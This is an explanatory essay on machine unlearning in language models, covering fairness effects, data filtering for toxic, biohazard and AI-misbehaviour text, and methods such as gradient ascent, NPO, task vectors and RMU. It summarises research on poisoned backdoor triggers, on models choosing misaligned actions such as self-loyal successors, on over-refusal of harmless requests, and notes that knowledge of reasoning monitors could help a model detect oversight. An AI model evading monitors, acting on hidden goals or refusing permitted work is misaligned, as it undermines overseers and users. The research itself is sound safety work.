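# Whether machine unlearning preserves a model's alignment with ethical principles

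## What unlearning is and which ethical properties it should leave intact

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data, knowledge or behaviour. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang gave the idea its modern form in 2015, and most of the early work served privacy law, which lets people demand that their records be erased. Developers have since also used unlearning to try to remove copyrighted books, instructions for weapons, hidden triggers planted by attackers, and abusive language. Many of these models were also deliberately given ethical properties, such as refusing dangerous requests or treating two groups of applicants alike. Unlearning usually alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these ethical properties depend on the same weights.

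### Forgetting, and the model it aims at

Suppose a lender trains a model on the repayment records of 50,000 past customers and uses it to score new applicants. Later, 400 of those customers ask the lender to erase their data. Deleting their rows from the database doesn't change the model, which has already learned from them. The 400 records are called the forget set, and the other 49,600 are the retain set. The lender could train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, and this model is called the retrained reference. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) notes that the literature widely regards such retraining as the "gold standard". It is also slow and expensive, so most unlearning methods try to get the same result faster and at lower cost.

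Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. A definition of success therefore has to compare distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual pair. Exact unlearning yields a model with the same distribution as the retrained reference. Approximate unlearning yields one within a stated tolerance of it. A popular way to state the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

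$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, someone who inspects the finished model can hardly tell which procedure produced it.

Exact unlearning is mostly impractical for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning* that full retraining is too expensive, as are schemes that divide the data among separately retrainable parts. Often nobody has trained a reference model that never saw the data to be forgotten. Yoon and colleagues observe that two well-known benchmarks do without one: RWKU, which tests the removal of knowledge about real people, and WMDP, which tests the removal of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. A model can score well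 on both by failing to answer, even if it does not resemble such a reference model.

The difference matters because a model can forget perfectly and still classify the forget set correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because a model generalises from the examples that remain. Most of the lender's 400 customers resemble thousands of others, so the retrained reference will score them about as well as before. Unlearning should remove only the knowledge that training on those particular records added. For a customer with an ordinary history, that may be almost nothing, in which case the model should hardly change.

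### Three requests that share the name

The lender's customers want particular records deleted. A publisher might want a model that knows nothing about a certain novelist, and a safety team might want one that no longer flatters its users or no longer responds to an attacker's hidden trigger. All three requests are called unlearning, though they have different goals.

When the aim is to delete records, a list of examples defines exactly what to remove. But nobody can list every sentence in a training corpus that bears on a novelist, or every passage that taught a model to flatter. Triantafillou and colleagues handle this by imagining the complete set of training examples that express the subject or behaviour. The developer has only a sample of that set, and the method has to generalise from the sample to the rest. The unlearned model should then be compared with a model trained without the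 complete set, which may be very different from one trained without the sample. With language models, the sample may not come from the training data, since researchers usually start from a pretrained model whose corpus they cannot see. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that there may be no natural set to leave out for a broad capability learned from very many kinds of example, so their definition does not apply there.

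Confusing the requests causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to delete known records failed catastrophically when the developer had found only some of the corrupted records.

When the target is a subject or behaviour, somebody must also decide what it includes. A request to forget bomb-making could cover only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and a request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his plots, quotations from his books or the film adaptations. Yoon and colleagues, who give these examples, conclude that such requests are matters of policy that cannot be settled by inspecting the training data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks targets by difficulty. Removing the effect of specific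 data points is relatively straightforward, removing general knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and removing capabilities that arise from combining several skills is hardest, because no identifiable examples account for them.

Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for deleting records and classify other requests as suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues instead call the deletion of records "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing subjects and behaviours. "Unlearning" is still commonly used for all of these, so readers have to check which kind of request an experiment tested.

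### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model acquires its values in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and so picks up grammar, chemistry, abusive language, and moral argument. At this point it has no settled habit of refusing, and it responds to a request for a poison recipe with whatever text it predicts will come next. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same request, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more probable. These later stages adjust the same weights that pretraining produced, and nothing sets aside a separate part of the network for values. Refusing also depends on knowledge, because the model can't deliberately decline a disguised request for a nerve agent unless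 it recognises what is being requested. An unlearning method that changes the weights to erase some chemistry may therefore weaken the refusal, or extend it to innocent questions about fertiliser.

Barez and colleagues describe value alignment as an emergent property of a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, and infer that removing specific knowledge cannot reliably correct the model's values. If they are right, such removal could presumably also damage good values by accident. They support their claim with argument rather than an experiment, so it is a reason to test for damage but not evidence of how much to expect.

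### Five properties to test

"The model stays aligned" is too vague a claim to check. It becomes testable when broken into properties that one can measure before and after the change:

- Refusal of harmful requests. Testers send requests that the model should decline and record the refusal rate, the share that it explicitly declines.
- Help with harmless requests. Testers do the same with innocent requests, including ones with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Each refusal here counts as over-refusal.
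- Honesty. The model should not invent an answer where it lacks the facts, and should not profess ignorance of something it still knows.
- Group fairness. Some stated rate should be equal between groups of people. Under equalised odds, a common choice, applicants with the same true outcome have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to.
- Recognition of harm. The model should be able to tell harmful material from harmless when someone asks it to, for instance when it screens comments for abuse or reviews code for security holes. A moderation tool needs this ability even if it never has to refuse anything.

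A model can keep one of these properties and lose another. For example, a model that declines every request has a perfect refusal rate but is unhelpful. Yoon and colleagues note that refusing everything also scores well on a common measure of forgetting, the overlap between the model's output and the reference answer, even though it moves the model away from the retrained reference model. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) note in *Fair Machine Unlearning* that a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalised odds, a fairness criterion, though it would be useless to a lender.

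Unlearning can make a model less honest even if the model still refuses harmful requests. A model that has lost the facts about a person may still refuse every weapons request, yet answer questions about that person with plausible inventions. Yoon and colleagues regard such inventions as an expected consequence of removing information. Unlearning can also weaken a model's ability to recognize harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might not identify similar ones in new contexts. Such a model could still refuse to help with attacks, so it would pass a test that measures only refusals.

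### Why perfect forgetting can still cost alignment

Unlearning research asks how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained reference. Someone who cares about alignment wants to know how far the model has moved from the original, and in which direction. Let $P$ be a model's score on any of the five properties. Then

$$|P_{\text{unlearned}} - P_{\text{original}}| \le |P_{\text{unlearned}} - P_{\text{reference}}| + |P_{\text{reference}} - P_{\text{original}}|.$$

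A better unlearning method shrinks the first term on the right. The second term depends on what the forget set contained, and a better method won't reduce it. Exact unlearning makes the first term zero, apart from randomness in training, so the model gains or loses whatever the reference did.

The size of the second term depends on what Kulynych and others call cross-influence, which is how much leaving one example out of training changes the probability that the model predicts a different example correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues use it to sort the possible outcomes of deleting a forget set. If the deleted examples have little influence on any predictions, the model stays as it was. If they mainly influence predictions about themselves, the model loses only those predictions. If they strongly influence other examples, a faithful deletion has to harm the predictions on those as well.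 These other examples could be loan decisions about a minority or harmful requests that the model used to decline.

To put invented numbers on the lender's case, suppose that 600 of the 50,000 customers belong to group B and that all 400 deletion requests come from them. Before the deletion, the model approves 80% of group A's good payers and 74% of group B's. Among people who will default, it approves 20% of group A and 18% of group B. Oesterling and colleagues measure unfairness by the average of these two gaps, which here is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 percentage points. A perfect unlearning method produces the same model as retraining without the deleted data. With 200 examples of group B left, that model might approve 62% of the group's good payers and 14% of its defaulters, while group A's rates stay the same. The gaps would then be 18 and 6 points, and their average would rise to 12.

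Oesterling and colleagues also prove that, for linear models and under standard assumptions about the loss and the data, the unfairness of the unlearned model is at most that of the retrained model plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The bound does not include the original model's fairness. Their remedy is to add a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, so that unlearning imitates a fairer model.

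Whether real deletions do much damage is less clear. In experiments on German credit data with gender as the sensitive attribute, *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports more bias after deletions from the unprivileged group than after equally large deletions from the privileged one. But *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) reports only weak changes in fairness after retraining without half of one group's data. Oesterling and colleagues saw ordinary unlearning methods become fairer on the Adult dataset, a standard income-prediction task, when all the deletions came from the minority. They suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers. The reference can therefore be more or less fair than the original, so one has to measure its fairness.

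Even perfect unlearning can weaken privacy, which is outside the five properties. If an organisation publishes a total before and after Alice withdraws her figure, anyone can recover the figure by subtraction, even though the organisation deleted it perfectly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data. That includes the data of people who never asked for deletion.

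When the forget set consists of poisoned examples, which an attacker added to the training data to induce bad behaviour, the reference model retrained without them should be better than the original because it lacks that behaviour. The risk in this case is that unlearning removes too little. Yoon and colleagues cite tests by Pawelczyk and others in which existing methods often left the induced behaviour in place.

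With language models, the conflict is sharpest when the forget set taught the model something good. Suppose a contractor wrote most of the examples that taught a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and the licence to use them then lapses. The reference model, retrained without those examples, will probably refuse less. Under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, an unlearned model must lose any capability it owes to the forget set, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. A method that keeps the refusals intact may be useful, but it has not unlearned the contractor's data. The developer can restore the refusals by training on new examples it has the right to use, but this changes the weights a second time, so the refusal rate needs to be measured again afterwards.

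## Deciding what to remove when a model may need harmful material to recognise harm

Before unlearning a subject, a developer has to decide how much of it to remove. Much of the knowledge that worries safety teams is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial applications. A description of how to break into a web server, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. Barez and colleagues argue that the model's own safeguards may also depend on such knowledge, so removing what it knows about security vulnerabilities, for instance, could leave blind spots.

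Suppose a developer strips a coding assistant of all knowledge of SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The assistant can no longer write the attack, but it may also miss the vulnerability in a customer's login page and write login pages with the same flaw. If a user asks for the attack in several innocent-sounding pieces, the assistant is less likely to recognise their purpose.

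Barez and colleagues argue for this effect but run no experiment on it. They assume that recognising harm takes much the same knowledge as causing it, which may be only partly true. Airport staff learn to spot a detonator without learning to build one, and a model might likewise recognise harm with only a rough idea of what is dangerous. Failing to refuse a request also matters less if the model has nothing harmful to disclose.

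One way to test the argument is to compare a model trained on the harmful material with one trained from scratch without it. The second model approximates the retrained reference, so any blind spot it has would remain even after perfect unlearning. The match is only approximate because automatic filters miss some harmful documents and discard some harmless ones.

### Producing, classifying and refusing

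Results from such models are easy to misread because they concern different abilities. A model produces harmful content when it writes an insult or explains how to make a virus spread more easily. It classifies harmful content when it labels someone else's text as abusive or dangerous. Refusing a request takes more than classifying it, since models usually learn to refuse in later training. A base model, which has had only pretraining, may therefore produce and classify abuse quite well but refuse almost nothing. A claim that filtering makes a model "safer" may mean only that the model produces less harmful content.

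### Toxic language

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large comparison for toxic language, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a widely used collection of web pages, after removing the pages that the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored as toxic. They repeated this with stricter and looser cut-offs. They measured production by prompting each model and scoring what it wrote. They measured classification by fine-tuning each model (training it a little further) on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text, then testing it on new ones.

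The strictest filter removed 39% of the text. Compared with the unfiltered model, toxic output fell by 52% on average, while classification scores fell by 5%. The classification score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples. A milder filter that removed 14% of the text cut toxic output by 24% and classification scores by 1.6%. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the *least* toxic 8% of the pages, classification scores rose by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 16%.

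This gives some support to the blind-spot argument, especially since the loss remained after every model had been trained on labelled examples of hate speech. But the loss was modest and concentrated in the hard cases. Smaller training sets could explain part of it, but probably not all, because classification improved by 1.8% even when a filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4.

Developers usually train a chatbot to behave after pretraining, and toxic text in the pretraining data might help or hinder that later training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about one billion weights. They gave every model the same amount of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a shortage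 of it cannot explain the differences between models. The models consistently got better at detecting toxicity on ToxiGen as the share of 4chan rose.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a form of preference training called DPO. The table gives the toxicity of the output, from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen and from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse.

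| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean data. With any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean-data model, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank above that.

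The advantage is less consistent after accounting for how much steering damages the model's general ability to predict text. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model did about equal damage. At those strengths, the 4chan model scored lower than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but higher on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of a network's internal activity. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If the unit vector $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, they define the feature's entanglement as

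$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

When toxicity is highly entangled with other features, pushing a model away from toxicity also shifts and damages an unrelated feature. Li and colleagues built a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions and gradually added data for one rare feature. As they did, its entanglement fell towards the average of the others. This suggests that a model trained on very little abusive text represents toxicity as the toy network represented the rare feature while its data was scarce, entangled with other features.

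In the larger models, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of individual attention heads, which are small components of each layer. When 4chan made up 25% of the data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average. This gain is small, but more heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 best.

These results concern producing and classifying toxic language. Li and colleagues came closest to testing refusal with an attack on 200 harmful requests, which used the model's weights to search for wording that would elicit a harmful answer. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model, so training on 4chan data alone did not make the model better at withholding harmful answers. With strong steering, the figures were 46% and 38.5%, a difference that could be due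 to chance with only 200 requests.

### Hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent experiment for technical knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, so they compiled a list of technical terms from papers on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to restore harmless documents from among those flagged in the final stage. They replaced the removed documents with others, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

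O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A model can score 46% on these questions without any knowledge of the subject by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering caused no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology. The models still lacked most of the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

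Filtering therefore reduced the production of these facts far more than it reduced toxic language. But the questions test factual recall, and O'Brien and colleagues say the questions do not directly measure the ability to cause biological harm. The result does not address another concern raised by Barez and colleagues, that a model could rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

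It is harder to say whether the filtered models have a blind spot. O'Brien and colleagues gave them an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, so they had evidently kept enough general biology and reading ability to use hazardous facts they were given.

A filtered model with a search tool could still help someone who wants to do harm, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could use the search tool directly. But a model that can follow a hazardous passage might also be able to classify one if the developer described what to look for. The open-book test doesn't show whether it can, because the model had to answer questions rather than judge danger.

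How filtering affects refusals is also an open question. O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction training because their tests did not need a chatbot, so their main results concern what the models know. The most important case for the blind-spot argument is a disguised request, where the model must recognise a dangerous technique from a few words with no passage to help it. Testing this would require giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training and then sending both the same disguised requests.

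The same experiments suggest that suppressing knowledge after training can leave a model less able to understand hazardous text than if it had never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models treated with circuit breaking did poorly on the open-book test even though the text they were given contained the answer. This helps prevent misuse by someone who supplies the facts, but a model that can't use a passage about a pathogen would presumably be a poor judge of whether the passage is dangerous.

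O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the hazardous facts with false ones, by rewriting the papers with errors and mixing them into the final stage of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Text about misbehaving AI

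Pretraining data also contains much writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers about models that deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that a model learns from this writing how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way. If so, a developer might want to remove this writing.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary data. Another was trained on data from which they had filtered most text about AI, along with text that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This filtering affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AIs choosing badly in high-stakes situations for one model and choosing well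 for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or loyal to itself. They generated 2,671 of the scenarios from articles, and these matched situations in the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
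|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data had only a slight preference for the aligned option. Filtering strengthened that preference, contrary to what a simple version of the blind-spot argument predicts. The test doesn't refute the argument, though, because each question describes both actions, and a model can choose the better one without being able to notice a danger that hasn't been described. The test measures how a model is inclined to act, which is separate from producing, classifying or refusing harmful content.

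Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it, so the training data still covers misbehaviour, but in a context that teaches the model what to do instead. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model probably lacked knowledge of the considerations involved in high-stakes situations, because its training data included almost no examples of an AI in one. Combining filtering with the good examples gave about the same result as the good examples alone.

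All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time in the article scenarios, against 9% for the model given good examples. The model that had read extra stories of misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data. This resembles the 4chan finding, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar reason: a behaviour may be easier to correct in later training when the model has already learned it clearly.

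Each condition had only one training run because runs were expensive, and the safety training focused on misuse rather than deception or power-seeking. It is also uncertain how much of pretraining's influence survives other kinds of later training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation, of about 0.3, between pretrained models' scores on individual questions and the scores of related models fine-tuned on narrow sets of mostly bad answers.

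### What to remove and what to keep

The results probably differ because the three kinds of material teach different things. Abuse consists largely of ordinary words and attitudes that appear all over the web, so a model can produce it without having been trained on much of it. Li and colleagues' model with no 4chan data still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen. Removing abusive text takes away clear examples of abuse but leaves most of what a model needs to produce it. A specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few technical papers, and a model that isn't trained on them has little else to reconstruct it from. Text about AI influences how a model predicts an assistant will behave, so the way the text presents the behaviour matters a great deal.

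For toxic language, the evidence favours keeping the knowledge and suppressing the output, particularly in a model that will moderate other people's writing. Preference training looks more promising for this than fine-tuning on example answers. The case for keeping the knowledge is weaker for a base model that people will use without further treatment, since abusive data made such models worse. For these models, a mild filter greatly reduces toxic output and slightly weakens classification. These findings come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and a larger model might learn to recognise abuse from fewer examples.

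For hazardous biology, the evidence favours removing the specialised details and keeping general biology. The developer also has to control what reaches the model through search tools and documents, because removal doesn't protect against hazardous details supplied that way. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues propose removing the dual-use knowledge from the model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge. Since nobody has shown that a filtered model recognises disguised requests, the developer should test this separately or assign the screening to another model that still has the knowledge.

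That conclusion doesn't carry over to cyber security. An attacker exploiting a piece of code and a reviewer fixing it often need the same fact, so the blind-spot argument is most plausible in the example that Barez and colleagues chose. Until someone runs the equivalent experiment on code, a developer whose model writes or reviews software has good reason to leave knowledge of common vulnerabilities in the model and restrict how the model uses it.

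For text about misbehaving AI, adding examples of good conduct works better than removing the bad ones. It can also be done with a model that is already trained. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual safety training, this model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average performance on general tests by about two percentage points. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering particular documents, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

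## Choosing a method by how it changes the model

Once a developer has decided what to remove, they have to choose a method. Most unlearning methods for language models resume training with an objective that has two parts. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

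Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. The first term is the average forget loss over the forget set $D_F$, the second is the average retain loss over the retain set $D_R$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which strongly affects how the model later answers questions about the forgotten subject. Suppose a chatbot answers "Lisbon" when asked where a certain novelist was born, and a developer has to remove that fact. The chatbot will still respond to the question afterward, perhaps with another city, an admission of ignorance, or gibberish.

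### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes the answers in the data more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set, in the hope of undoing the steps that taught the model those answers. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and training lowers it.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradient ascent tends to wreck the model. The loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "Lisbon" from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the loss as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers that the model has already forgotten. In a simple classifier, the gradient with respect to the answer's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's current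 probability, so it rises from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to almost 1 when $p$ is near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They took a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had learned about all 200 and tried to make it forget some. When they removed 1% of the data, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth training step and then deteriorated rapidly. Stopping early avoids the worst damage, but the best stopping point varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

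Models unlearned with gradient ascent often answer questions about the forgotten subject with repeated words or gibberish. Gu and colleagues found that these models give very high scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens at the start of an answer. In the novelist's case, the chatbot might print a row of identical symbols.

The outcome can be different when the model already tends to refuse harmful requests. In *The gains do not make up for the losses*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat, with 1,400 harmful examples as the forget set, and stopped before the output became meaningless. The model then refused harmful requests more often, although the forget set contained no refusals. Its internal activity on harmful prompts had moved towards the region associated with prompts that the original model refused. The same shift occurred for harmless prompts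 with alarming words, and the model refused many more of those too.

When gradient ascent lowers the probability of one answer, it must raise the probability of others, and a model with preference training has refusals readily available. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues report significant safety gains only for Llama-2-chat, the only one of their three models with preference training. A developer therefore can't predict the result of gradient ascent from the forget set alone.

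### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair for gradient ascent. They adapt DPO, a form of preference training, by treating each answer in the forget set as rejected and leaving out the preferred answer. Let $r$ be the new model's probability of the answer divided by the old model's:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

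The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one can't fall below zero.

The gradient shows why NPO is gentler. The old model is fixed, so the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{GA}.$$

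For each example, this is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight. At the start, the new and old models are identical, so $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. As the answer becomes less probable, the weight shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

| $\log r$ | Fall in the answer's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| −5 | about 150-fold | 0.76 |
| −10 | about 22,000-fold | 0.54 |
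| −20 | about 500-million-fold | 0.24 |
| −40 | about $2\times10^{17}$-fold | 0.04 |

These falls are less extreme than they look, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens, $\log r = -20$ means that each token is about 2.7 times less probable on average. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.24 when $\log r$ is only −2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

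Zhang and colleagues also prove that the weights drift from the original model more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, when the forget examples have little in common with one another. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. A language model is far more complicated, but on TOFU the NPO models also moved away from the original much more slowly than those trained with gradient ascent.

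NPO's weight changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. If making a poison recipe less probable also weakens an unrelated refusal, the first NPO step weakens that refusal exactly as much as a gradient-ascent step of the same size. NPO limits such damage by making later updates smaller, but the developer still needs a retain set to protect particular behaviour.

When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently and in the right form but with wrong details. For example, the chatbot might say that the novelist was born in Porto. A model retrained without text about the novelist might well guess in the same way, so the result is good by that standard, even though it misleads the user. NPO does not always leave the model this fluent. In an example from Gu and colleagues, who used other models and a forget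 set of hazardous biology, an NPO model produced abnormal repeated tokens when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risk to the heart.

### Subtracting a task vector

A developer can also train a copy of the model to behave badly and then move the original in the opposite direction. They fine-tune the copy on, say, toxic text, and subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference $\tau$, called a task vector, records what the fine-tuning changed. They then subtract a multiple $a$ of it from the original:

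$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - a\,\tau.$$

In this basic form there is no retain loss. The developer can limit the damage only by choosing a smaller $a$.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The edited model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original. A random vector had little effect on toxicity, so disturbing the weights does not alone explain the improvement.

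The method worked less well on a larger model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), ordinary task vectors failed to reduce the toxicity of LLaMA-2-7B effectively without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxicity vector shares with other task vectors. Fine-tuning on toxic text presumably also teaches a model things that any fine-tuning would, and subtracting the vector removes those too. The paper proposes comparing the toxicity vector with the vectors of seven unrelated models, trained on material such as physics books and instructions, and subtracting only the part unique to toxicity. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

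The shared part could be a particular problem for refusals. A copy fine-tuned on helpful answers to harmful questions learns harmful content, but it may also learn to comply with any request. Subtracting its vector would then make the model less compliant in general, which may be why Zhao and colleagues' chat model refused many more harmless requests after subtraction, as well as more harmful ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also cautions that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding or subtracting vectors can produce behaviour that simple arithmetic doesn't predict.

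### Misdirecting the model's representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation, that the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to produce the same meaningless representation for anything in the forget set. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its objective as

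$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how long the target vector is, and $\alpha$ weights the retain loss. The first term pulls hazardous text towards the target $cu$. The second holds the representation of ordinary text where it was.

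If this succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the hazardous question was, so they have little information for producing an answer. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that the next-token scores then become partly random. In experiments, RMU models gave lower scores to the tokens they produced, a sign of low confidence. Their answers on the forgotten subject are therefore wrong or nonsensical, though they can still read smoothly. For example, Gu and colleagues' RMU model produced a made-up description of Vioxx.

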